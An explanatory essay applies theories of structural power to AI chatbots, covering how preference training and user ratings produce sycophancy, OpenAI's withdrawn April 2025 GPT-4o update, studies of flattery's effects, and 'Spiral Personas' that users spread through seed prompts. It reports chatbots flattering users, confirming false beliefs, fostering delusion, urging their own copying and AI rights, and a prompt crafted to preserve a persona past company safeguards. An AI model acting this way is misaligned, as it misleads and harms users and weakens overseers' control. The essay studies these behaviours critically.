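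The old man is a good example of power that doesn't rest on possible retaliation, but he has little in common with an investor. The giant corporation matters to the government because it really can leave, and its owner could choose to stay and pay higher taxes. Lukes could count the owner as powerful without a new category. Abizadeh's category adds more when people adjust to a company out of habit or a mistaken belief about what it would do.

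### The owner who cannot move

Abizadeh's most controversial claim is that people can have power over an outcome without helping to cause it. He starts with a simpler case, in which one assassin poisons a victim and another shoots the victim dead before the poison works. The poisoner has ensured the death without causing it. Abizadeh reasons that if an agent can exercise power in this way by acting, an agent should also be able to have it without acting.

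He then describes a small business owner who wants low taxes but has to stay where he is for family reasons, whatever the tax rate. Hundreds of other small owners would leave if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low. The owner who has to stay contributes nothing to this, not even a possible threat. Abizadeh says this owner still has structural power.

This looks like the confusion Barry and Dowding warned about, between having power and having good prospects of success. Abizadeh answers that the outcome varies with what the owner wants. Suppose small businesses come to depend on highly educated workers, and only higher taxes can pay for the education, so all the owners now prefer higher taxes. The government raises them to keep the mobile owners from leaving, and the immobile owner again gets what he wants. But if a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you have only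 benefited, because she would have splashed it whatever you wanted. Even a regular benefit does not have to involve power. Someone who likes clean water and has a reliable supply has no structural power over what comes out of the tap, because if she came to prefer kombucha, she would still get water.

But the immobile owner's taxes would change with his preferences only if the other owners' preferences changed too. If he alone came to want better schools and higher taxes, his taxes would stay low. In the water example, Abizadeh considers what would happen if one person alone wanted something different. By that standard, the owner has no more power over his taxes than that person has over her tap water.

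Abizadeh could reply that the owners' preferences change together because they have similar positions in the economy, while a taste for kombucha is a personal quirk. This difference is real, and it supports the conclusion that small business owners have power as a class and that this man reliably shares in the benefits. But it doesn't show that he has any power himself, and systematic luck describes his situation rather well. Abizadeh suspects that resentment would be out of place towards a person whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences, although others might reasonably ask that person to help prevent harm. Iris Marion Young asked much the same of people who contribute to an injustice without being to blame for it.

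A definition that requires choice avoids the problem. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert proposes that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. By this definition, the immobile owner has no power over the tax rate, while the owner of the giant corporation has power over it to the extent that he can determine it by choosing whether the corporation leaves. The definition does not require agents to be conscious of wielding power, so a godfather who has never thought about his henchmen's obedience can still have power if he can direct them.

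Gilabert's definition allows for degrees of power and for power held by organised groups. A worker who negotiates alone with an employer has very little power, while a union has much more. Gilabert treats structures as resources for agents, so a system of property rights has no power of its own but gives an owner something to bargain with. The definition therefore provides no name for effects that no agent could determine. Guzzini (1993), writing about international relations, suggested reserving "power" for agents and calling those effects "governance", though that word may wrongly imply that someone governs the process.

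### One vote in five and one in a million

Suppose all five members of a committee vote for a proposal that needs three votes to pass. No single vote is decisive, because the proposal would still pass by four votes to one if any one member voted against it. But any three members form a decisive coalition, a set of people who can settle the result together. Each vote is a necessary part of some three-member coalition, so by the NESS test it is a partial cause of the result. By Gilabert's definition, the committee has power over the result, although no member can determine it alone once the other four have made up their minds.

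The chance that a single vote is decisive depends on how the others are likely to vote. Suppose that n people vote yes or no, where n is an odd number, that they vote independently, and that each is equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote decides if the other n − 1 people split evenly. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, and 6 of these are ties, so the chance is 6/16, or 37.5%. For large n, the chance is approximately

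√(2 / (πn)).

The chance that a single vote decides the outcome falls with the square root of the number of voters, so with a hundred times as many voters it is a tenth as large. With a million voters it is about 1 in 1,250. The table compares this with two other cases. In the first, each voter is slightly more likely to vote yes than no. In the second, nobody knows beforehand which way people lean, so any probability of a yes vote from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

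| Number of voters | Each votes yes with probability 50% | Each votes yes with probability 51% | Any probability equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20% |
| 101 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 1% |
| 10,001 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,001 | 0.08% | practically zero | 0.0001% |

Suppose a million people use one chatbot, and its provider will keep a certain feature only if most of them turn it on. Each user's choice then works like a vote. Together the users decide whether the feature stays, but a single user has at best about a 1 in 1,250 chance of changing the outcome. The provider can keep or remove the feature regardless of the count.

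A small chance of being decisive can still matter if enough depends on the result. If the feature does one dollar's worth of harm to each of the million users, a decisive choice against it prevents a million dollars' worth of harm. A user with a 0.0008 chance of being decisive therefore prevents $800 worth of harm on average by turning it off. That benefit almost disappears if each user is even slightly more likely to turn the feature on than off, as in the 51% column. Real products rarely divide their users evenly, so for most of them 0.0008 is far too high.

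The calculation also assumes that users choose independently, which they probably don't. They copy one another, like the rioters in Granovetter's model, and they all get advice from the same system. One user's choice may therefore prompt many others, or it may make no difference because everyone else is already following a fashion. The calculation further assumes that the outcome changes only when a majority is reached. A provider might instead adjust its product slightly in response to every choice. Each user would then certainly have an effect, but only about a millionth of the total, and no one could be decisive.

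Users also differ from committee members because nobody has asked them to decide anything, and few of them know the combined effect of their use. If they would dislike that effect, Abizadeh's welcome test implies that they have caused it without exercising power over it, like the man who took out his wallet.

### A company that gains from something it did not plan

Suppose so many job applicants have experience with one company's AI assistant that employers start asking for it. Other applicants then learn to use the assistant because employers ask for that experience. The company's sales rise, though it neither planned nor encouraged any of this.

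Barry would count the extra sales as luck to the extent that the company would have made them without trying. To see whether the company also has power, he would ask how much opposition it could overcome if employers preferred a rival's assistant. Dowding would call the gain systematic luck if it goes to whichever company happens to have the most popular product. He would look for a challenge, such as a proposed law to make switching between assistants easier, and see whether the company managed to weaken it. Lukes and Haglund would ask how the company's product became the most popular and what keeps rivals out.

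For Abizadeh, it matters what would happen if the company wanted something else. Suppose it wanted people to learn a newer, more expensive version. If the company's market position led employers to anticipate this and change their job advertisements without being asked, the company would have structural power. If employers kept asking for the old version, the company would merely have benefited.

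Under Gilabert's definition, the company's power depends on what it could choose to do. It might be able to end the habit by withdrawing the product, or weaken it by making the assistant work more like its rivals, so that experience with any of them would be enough. To that extent, the company has power over the outcome, even though it never planned it. It can't easily use this power while it doesn't know about the habit, but its sales staff will probably notice before long, and then it can decide whether to let the habit continue.

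## Chatbots that flatter and the user ratings that train them

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A woman who asks whether to quit her job and sell candles online may be told that her plan is brave and well thought out, whether or not her figures support it. A company can end up with such a chatbot without wanting one, because it trains the chatbot partly on what users approve of. The company also profits from the flattery if pleased users come back.

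### How approval becomes behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. To turn it into an assistant, they train it further on people's judgements of its answers. In the standard method, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which scores new answers by predicting how people would judge them. The chatbot then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

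A formula usually links the scores to people's choices. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If people pick an agreeable answer over an accurate one 55% of the time, the formula scores the agreeable answer 0.2 points higher. Developers penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the original model, since it might otherwise learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of that penalty, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β).

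With β at 1, a chatbot that used to give each answer half the time would give the agreeable one 55% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β at 0.1, it would give the agreeable answer 88% of the time, so users would get the accurate answer only 12% of the time, even though 45% of the raters' choices favoured it. These numbers are invented, but a weak penalty exaggerates whatever leaning the raters have.

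Raters can prefer agreement for innocent reasons. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will think an answer that repeats it is correct. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that both human raters and preference models often chose a sycophantic answer over a truthful correction. It also cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that models trained to be warm and empathic are more sycophantic. A developer who only wanted a friendlier chatbot could therefore also get a more sycophantic one.

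Companies can also train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give during ordinary use. Users rate how an answer seems at that moment, usually before they have acted on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company later reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

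OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

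To see how this might happen, suppose that in the earlier example the agreeable answer is 0.2 points ahead on user ratings but 0.3 points behind on a second signal for accuracy, and that β is 0.1. The result depends on how much weight the developer gives each signal.

| Weight on user ratings | Lead of the agreeable answer | How often the trained chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.300 | 5% |
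| 25% | −0.175 | 15% |
| 50% | −0.050 | 38% |
| 75% | +0.075 | 68% |
| 100% | +0.200 | 88% |

In this example, raising the weight on user ratings is enough to make the chatbot flatter people, even if no one decides that it should. Someone might raise it because a thumbs-down is often a good sign that an answer was wrong.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI had not explicitly told its testers to look for it, and none of the tests required before release measured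 it.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured whether users liked the new version, which had become better at pleasing them. A larger test of the same kind would probably have given the same reassuring result.

OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over a few experts' impressions, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving all users back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

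The company then promised to treat bad behaviour of this kind as a reason to block a release, even if A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's two accounts differ somewhat about the cause. In the first, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it blames several changes and calls that explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes the underlying data, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

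### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-5, one model each from Google and Anthropic, and seven that anyone can download. The tests ran from March to August 2025.

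One comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The test used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew worsened a tendency that already existed.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

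People who discussed their own conflicts with the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who discussed theirs with the critical version. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where willingness to do these things was 21% and 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

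People liked the agreeable version better. In the live chats, they trusted it 8 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Many described it as objective or fair. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human. These participants rated the reply more highly, but its effect on their judgement was about the same.

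The study compared a chatbot that approved of everything with one that condemned everything, so some of the preference for the first may be a dislike of being told off. It did not test the kind of advice a tactful friend might give, and it had no group without a chatbot. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The main results are intentions that participants stated right after a single conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

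*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then got no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

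The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

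Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a flattering adviser can still mention things the user had overlooked. This fits the investment task, where the chatbot can supply relevant facts. It can do less in a quarrel, since it has only the user's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain why the two studies reached such different results.

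### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often conversations go badly in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They were interested in whether a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They used three categories:

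- **Reality distortion.** Claude confirms a user's belief that relatives and government agencies are watching him.
- **Value judgement distortion.** Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says she should leave, without asking what matters to her.
- **Action distortion.** Claude writes a user's messages to a love interest word for word, and he sends them.

The researchers also recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot or a personal crisis.

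To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Severe potential was rarer in the other two categories. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% in software development.

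These rates are rough. The larger model's grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a generous standard on a scale with only four levels. Because real cases are so rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the rate. If the model wrongly graded just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low.

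The study measured more than sycophancy. It also covered behavior that can occur without flattery, such as a chatbot writing someone's love letters. But in the reality distortion cases, the most common mechanism was validating what the user already believed. Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in a way that went against their values, and many of those users expressed regret. Users can mark down a harm only if they notice it, so a developer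 who trains on ratings may never learn about the false beliefs, though they will learn about actions that users regret.

This doesn't prove that users prefer the harmful answers, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and several of its researchers work for that company. Potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers could not say whether the cause was new models, different people leaving ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide.

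Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt a chatbot into the behaviours they were studying, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was harmful. Unlike the raw ratings, then, this preference model did not lean towards harmful answers, but it didn't correct the chatbot's behaviour either. The effect of ratings therefore depends on what a company does with them before using them in training.

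### How sycophantic newer models are

In the broadest recent comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment and much less so than the version instructed to flatter. They found no clear trend over time, whereas newer models should have been more sycophantic if competition were steadily pushing companies towards flattery. But the comparison covers only first replies about economic decisions, and flattery may build up over a long conversation about someone's marriage.

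Other researchers measure different behaviours under the same name. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which studies where in training sycophancy emerges, uses three tests. The first counts how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The second counts how often it repeats the user's opinions on subjects like politics, and the third measures how far it protects the user's self-image. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the third if, for example, it kept to the right answer about the capital of France but told all users that they had handled their divorces well.

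The question's wording matters too. *SyPS* (2026) varied the prompts for the same social situations and found that some models affirm the user consistently, while others' responses change with the phrasing. Requests for validation and emotional pressure tended to increase sycophancy, and instructions against it tended to reduce it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences between chat apps and the default API connections that programmers use, so a test through one may not show what users of the other see.

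A model's size may also affect how much it flatters users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Those models are now several generations old, and the 54-model comparison gives no evidence that the trend continued.

### A market where the flatterer wins

The fear that competition favours flattery can be put in a simple model. Suppose two chatbots each start with half the market. One is candid and the other flatters. Every month, the flatterer's share relative to its rival's grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10.5%. After t months the ratio of the two shares is e^(0.1t), and the flatterer's share of the market is

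1 / (1 + e^(−0.1t)).

| Months | Flatterer's share | Candid chatbot's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 35% |
| 12 | 77% | 23% |
| 24 | 92% | 8% |

Flattery can spread in this market even if nobody wants it overall. All the users might say, if asked, that they would prefer candid advice. But they decide only whether to open the same app again, not what chatbots in general should be like, and a pleasant conversation makes them slightly more likely to return. The growth rate is an assumption. Cheng and colleagues found a 13% difference in ratings of the likelihood of returning, which is weak evidence of monthly growth in a real market.

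The model could be wrong if users value accuracy. Let p be the flattering chatbot's monthly gain from pleasing users and c its monthly loss from users who leave after bad advice. The ratio of its market share to its rival's is then multiplied by e^(p − c) each month. If p is 0.1 and c is 0.12, its share falls from half the market to about 44% in a year. Whether c is that large depends on how quickly users discover the bad advice. Programmers soon notice when their code fails, and software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. But someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may not find out that the friend would have forgiven her.

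Flattery may also stop attracting people beyond a certain point. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want. If so, a chatbot that flattered more would lose users, and competition would keep flattery near its current level. A minority may still want much more flattery than the average user, including people who became strongly attached to GPT-4o's manner.

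The candid provider could also copy its rival. If it does so after six months, the shares stay at 65% and 35%, and every user now gets flattery. If it does so on the first day, each company keeps half the market and neither gains anything. Two flatterers that both became candid on the same day would also keep their shares, but, as with Granovetter's rioters, somebody has to go first.

A provider could instead compete by offering a more candid chatbot. That would work only if customers could tell which chatbot is more candid, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the flattering one as objective. Published sycophancy scores would help if companies and researchers could agree on which kind of sycophancy to measure.

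### Who could have acted otherwise

OpenAI was in control of the April update. It chose the reward signals, overruled its testers' doubts and decided to release the model. Four days after the release began, it started restoring the old version. OpenAI's conduct passes Lukes's test because the company could have acted differently, and later did, with a significant effect on a very large number of people. It also passes Gilabert's test because the company could voluntarily determine whether users got the flattering version. Neither test requires OpenAI to have intended the flattery.

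Before the release, the company had a few impressions from experts and no measurement of sycophancy. By Sunday it had seen how the model behaved with the public, and it acted. It is responsible for the original release mainly because it had discussed the risk but hadn't tested for it.

Competition didn't stop OpenAI from withdrawing the update, and the withdrawal doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and Conlon and Schwardmann put the number at 900 million in February 2026, though many other things affected that growth. The withdrawal was also an easy test, because the excessive flattery had embarrassed the company and many users may not have liked it for long.

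The ordinary level of sycophancy is a harder case. Models from several companies were sycophantic before the April update, and withdrawing the update did not change that. Each provider can change its own chatbot, but none can set the level for the whole industry. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and suggest that regulators require sycophancy tests before release. If such a rule included a limit, no provider would have to give up a competitive advantage before its rivals did. Conlon and Schwardmann see less reason for alarm, because their participants did not demand more flattery and the models were not becoming more sycophantic. But even if sycophancy is not increasing, its current level could still harm some people.

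Providers can no longer say they don't know that their chatbots side too readily with users. A company that knows this and leaves its chatbot unchanged is in much the same position as Lukes's suburban official who leaves the ban on apartment buildings in place. Its best defence would be that users would go elsewhere if the chatbot agreed with them less. Neither experiment shows whether they would, because neither compared today's chatbots with slightly more candid ones. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more flattery.

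Users have much less control. A thumbs-up is one rating among millions. The pooled ratings are a little like a collective decision, but most of the people who gave them had no idea that they might be deciding how a chatbot would talk to strangers. *SyPS* suggests that asking for criticism will often help users in their own conversations, but they will only think to ask if they suspect flattery.

A provider could find out how many users it would lose by making its chatbot more candid if it gave a small share of them a slightly more candid version for several months and counted how many left. Outsiders can't run that test on ChatGPT, so unless OpenAI publishes such results, they have to take its word for how little choice it has.

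## Chatbot personas that users spread

In spring 2025, some GPT-4o users began to report that their chatbots had woken up. The chatbots had names, talked about spirals and recursion, and claimed to be self-aware. Many users posted their chatbots' writings online, along with prompts that would produce a similar character in someone else's chat. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the software engineer Adele Lopez (2025) called these characters Spiral Personas. A persona is a role that a chatbot keeps up through a conversation, and one model can play many.

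Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the next months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. In her typical case, a user announces an awakening in April. In May, he introduces the persona on Reddit with a long statement that the chatbot wrote. By June the user and the persona, together called a dyad, have a project, and by July the chatbot writes nearly everything posted under the user's name. Activity fell in August. The timing varies between cases, and Lopez chose this order partly to make the story easier to follow.

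She sorted the projects into five kinds:

- **Seeds.** Short prompts that call up a similar persona in another chat.
- **Spores.** Longer descriptions of one particular persona, which let a user restore it later or move it to another company's model.
- **Transmission.** Subreddits, Discord servers and websites where users share seeds, spores and the ideas that go with them.
- **Manifestos.** Treatises on spirals and consciousness, many of them meant to end up in the training data of future models.
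- **AI rights.** Campaigns for AI systems to have rights, such as a memory that lasts from one chat to the next.

### What public posts can show

Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. When readers asked for numbers, she had recorded 115 cases and guessed, without much confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all. ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so her guess amounts to one in every 80,000 to 400,000 users.

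The true number could be much higher, because most people write little or nothing online. One commenter thought a million affected users was plausible. Public posts also can't show how many people met such a persona, found it tiresome and ended the chat. Lopez looked for people who post on behalf of a persona, so her cases can't show how often a persona leads its user to post. She names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of other Reddit users.

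She later weakened some of her claims. In 2025 she described the projects as a very consistent development, but in her March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, she found them in about 30% of cases. After a reader asked for data, she also toned down her statements about how many personas do harm, though she still thinks most do.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also describes a case from private conversations, in which a user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted the message into several new chats and kept revising it, and the chatbot said that the message had caused "emergent behavior". This case confirms that people do this, but it doesn't show how many people do.

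### How a persona gets from one chat to the next

A language model continues the text it is given, so a conversation that has turned mystical tends to stay mystical. Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced Spiral Personas spontaneously, while most others could produce them if the user tried. Results from a test called Spiral-Bench are consistent with her view. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes how the test works. One model plays a user and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns, starting from each of 30 prompts on subjects such as conspiracies and AI consciousness. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 flattered and escalated much less than GPT-4o on this test and pushed back more. It is still unclear why the theme is spirals, and Lopez has found no explanation she believes.

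On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT became able to draw on a user's earlier chats. Before that, only the user's standing instructions and a list of saved details carried over into a new chat, so less of a persona survived unless the user pasted in some of the old text. Users credit the memory feature with helping their personas develop, but the rise began more than a week earlier, so the feature can't have started it. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March did. The more famous update, which OpenAI withdrew because it made the model flatter users, came after the memory feature.

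Users also have to want to post the results. One commenter on Lopez's post pointed out that anyone who believed a chatbot was a conscious being in distress would have a good reason to spread its message. That belief is easier to hold if you don't know the same model is giving other people much the same revelation. According to Lopez, some users were upset to find their insights on other people's accounts and concluded that someone had stolen them.

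Once a seed is online, a stranger can paste it into a chat. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half produced the intended sort of persona. Spores carry personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Some users also copy replies between two chatbots so they can talk to each other. One user joked about being used as a "copy and paste bot".

The posts may also reach the training data of later models, but nobody has shown that this has made a model more prone to Spiral Personas. Similar themes have also appeared without such training. CivAI recounts Anthropic's finding that when its model Claude Opus 4 talked to itself, the conversation tended to drift towards spirituality and sometimes spirals. A commenter on Lopez's first post noted that the training data for Anthropic's models of that generation ended before April 2025, so the models probably hadn't learned this from the posts.

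Similar personas can therefore come from copying or from one model saying similar things to many people. A small calculation shows why it matters which is more common. Suppose GPT-4o produces s new personas a month without any seed, and each persona leads, through posted text, to R further ones on average. If R is below 1, those s personas and everything that descends from them add up to

s + sR + sR² + … = s / (1 − R).

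With s at 1,000 and R at 0.2, the total is 1,250 personas, only 250 of which come from copying. If the company then removed GPT-4o, the next rounds of copying would produce 200, 40 and 8 personas, and the spread would soon die out. With R at 1.2, each round would be larger than the last, and removing GPT-4o would not stop the spread.

The available evidence suggests that R was below 1. About half the accounts that Lopez was tracking for CivAI stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Some of those users might have lost interest anyway. Removing the model may also have lowered R, if its successors respond less readily to seeds. A count of new cases before and after the withdrawal would be stronger evidence.

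### Are the users hosts?

Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user and also gets the user to spread it. *Persona Parasitology* (2026) extends this comparison using predictions from biology. In its account, the thing that reproduces is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and the persona is only a symptom, like a cough. Even a kind and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that does a lot of damage.

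A biological parasite gains by taking resources from its host, but it loses if the host dies before passing it on. By analogy, a persona that depends on a long private relationship should do fairly little harm, since its user has to keep coming back. One that spreads through public posts can do more. One that spreads through training data can do the most, because its user only has to upload a manifesto once. From this, *Persona Parasitology* derives four predictions:

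1. Distinct variants will develop for different routes, such as private relationships and public forums.
2. Features that help with copying, like advocacy for AI rights, will persist, while decoration such as spirals will change.
3. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones will appear within months.
4. Cases will divide into the nearly harmless and the severe, with fewer in between.

The first prediction can be checked in late 2026. If the personas still look much the same then, that counts against strong selection. Checking would require a systematic collection of cases sorted by how they spread, and Lopez's 115 cases were not meant to serve that purpose. The fourth prediction is the least certain, and its author agrees.

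One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objected that models don't evolve by natural selection, because companies train them and then copy them without errors. That is true of the models, but the comparison concerns posted text, which people do alter as they copy it. A better objection is that selection may not be needed to explain the cases. Another commenter argued that training had taught GPT-4o that some users love vaguely spiritual nonsense, and noted that new cases seemed to stop forming in large numbers once the model was gone. This training account explains most of what Lopez saw with fewer assumptions.

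A commenter on Lopez's post objected that it ignored what users think they are doing, comparing it to a study of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that she had avoided diagnosing strangers, and that an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy too. Her answer works only if the persona harms the user, and users' posts are poor evidence of harm. Some users may be playing a role or writing science fiction together, while others may be lonely and have found company. Lopez herself reports effects ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, she rejects the word "cult" because the AI systems don't coordinate and people organise themselves around them.

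But some users were not playing. CivAI quotes one who apologised for all his posts and said the chatbot had been inducing psychosis in him. Another believed for six months that his AI might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged the story. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had only been trying to please him. Lopez warns that this reply may also have been flattery.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

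A much larger group of users wanted to save GPT-4o itself. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it as ChatGPT's default, and most users lose access to it |
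| A few days later | OpenAI restores it for paying subscribers |
| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that the service may switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user chose |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts about the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. Of the 31 posts that used words like "forced", about half also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. In the longer period that Wu covers, 37% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to trust or a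 continuing relationship, and 29% to users' rights. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted the posts.

OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it was now retiring the model because newer ones had improved in those respects and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company gave no absolute number, but ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that February, so 0.1% would be at most 900,000 people a day. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it.

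Posting peaked around the retirement, which went ahead anyway. Programmers could still use some versions through the API, but Wu notes that four days later OpenAI withdrew the one it had offered as ChatGPT's version. By then, some users were building their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

### Copies without a wish to be copied

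A chain letter that promises good luck to anyone who sends ten copies will outlast one that doesn't, because people keep copying it. The letter can spread without having any goals, and repeated copying may change its original wording. One commenter on Lopez's post explained the personas in this way, and another observed that a tapeworm lays millions of eggs without planning to infect people. Chatbots write an enormous number of messages, and if a few urge readers to pass them on, strangers are most likely to see those.

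An agent that wanted to be copied would change its methods when they failed. If mysticism began to put people off, it might try investment tips. A pattern with no such aim would become rarer, although someone might happen to write a variant with investment tips, which might then spread in its place. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, and no one has yet shown that a Spiral Persona changes its methods in order to be copied.

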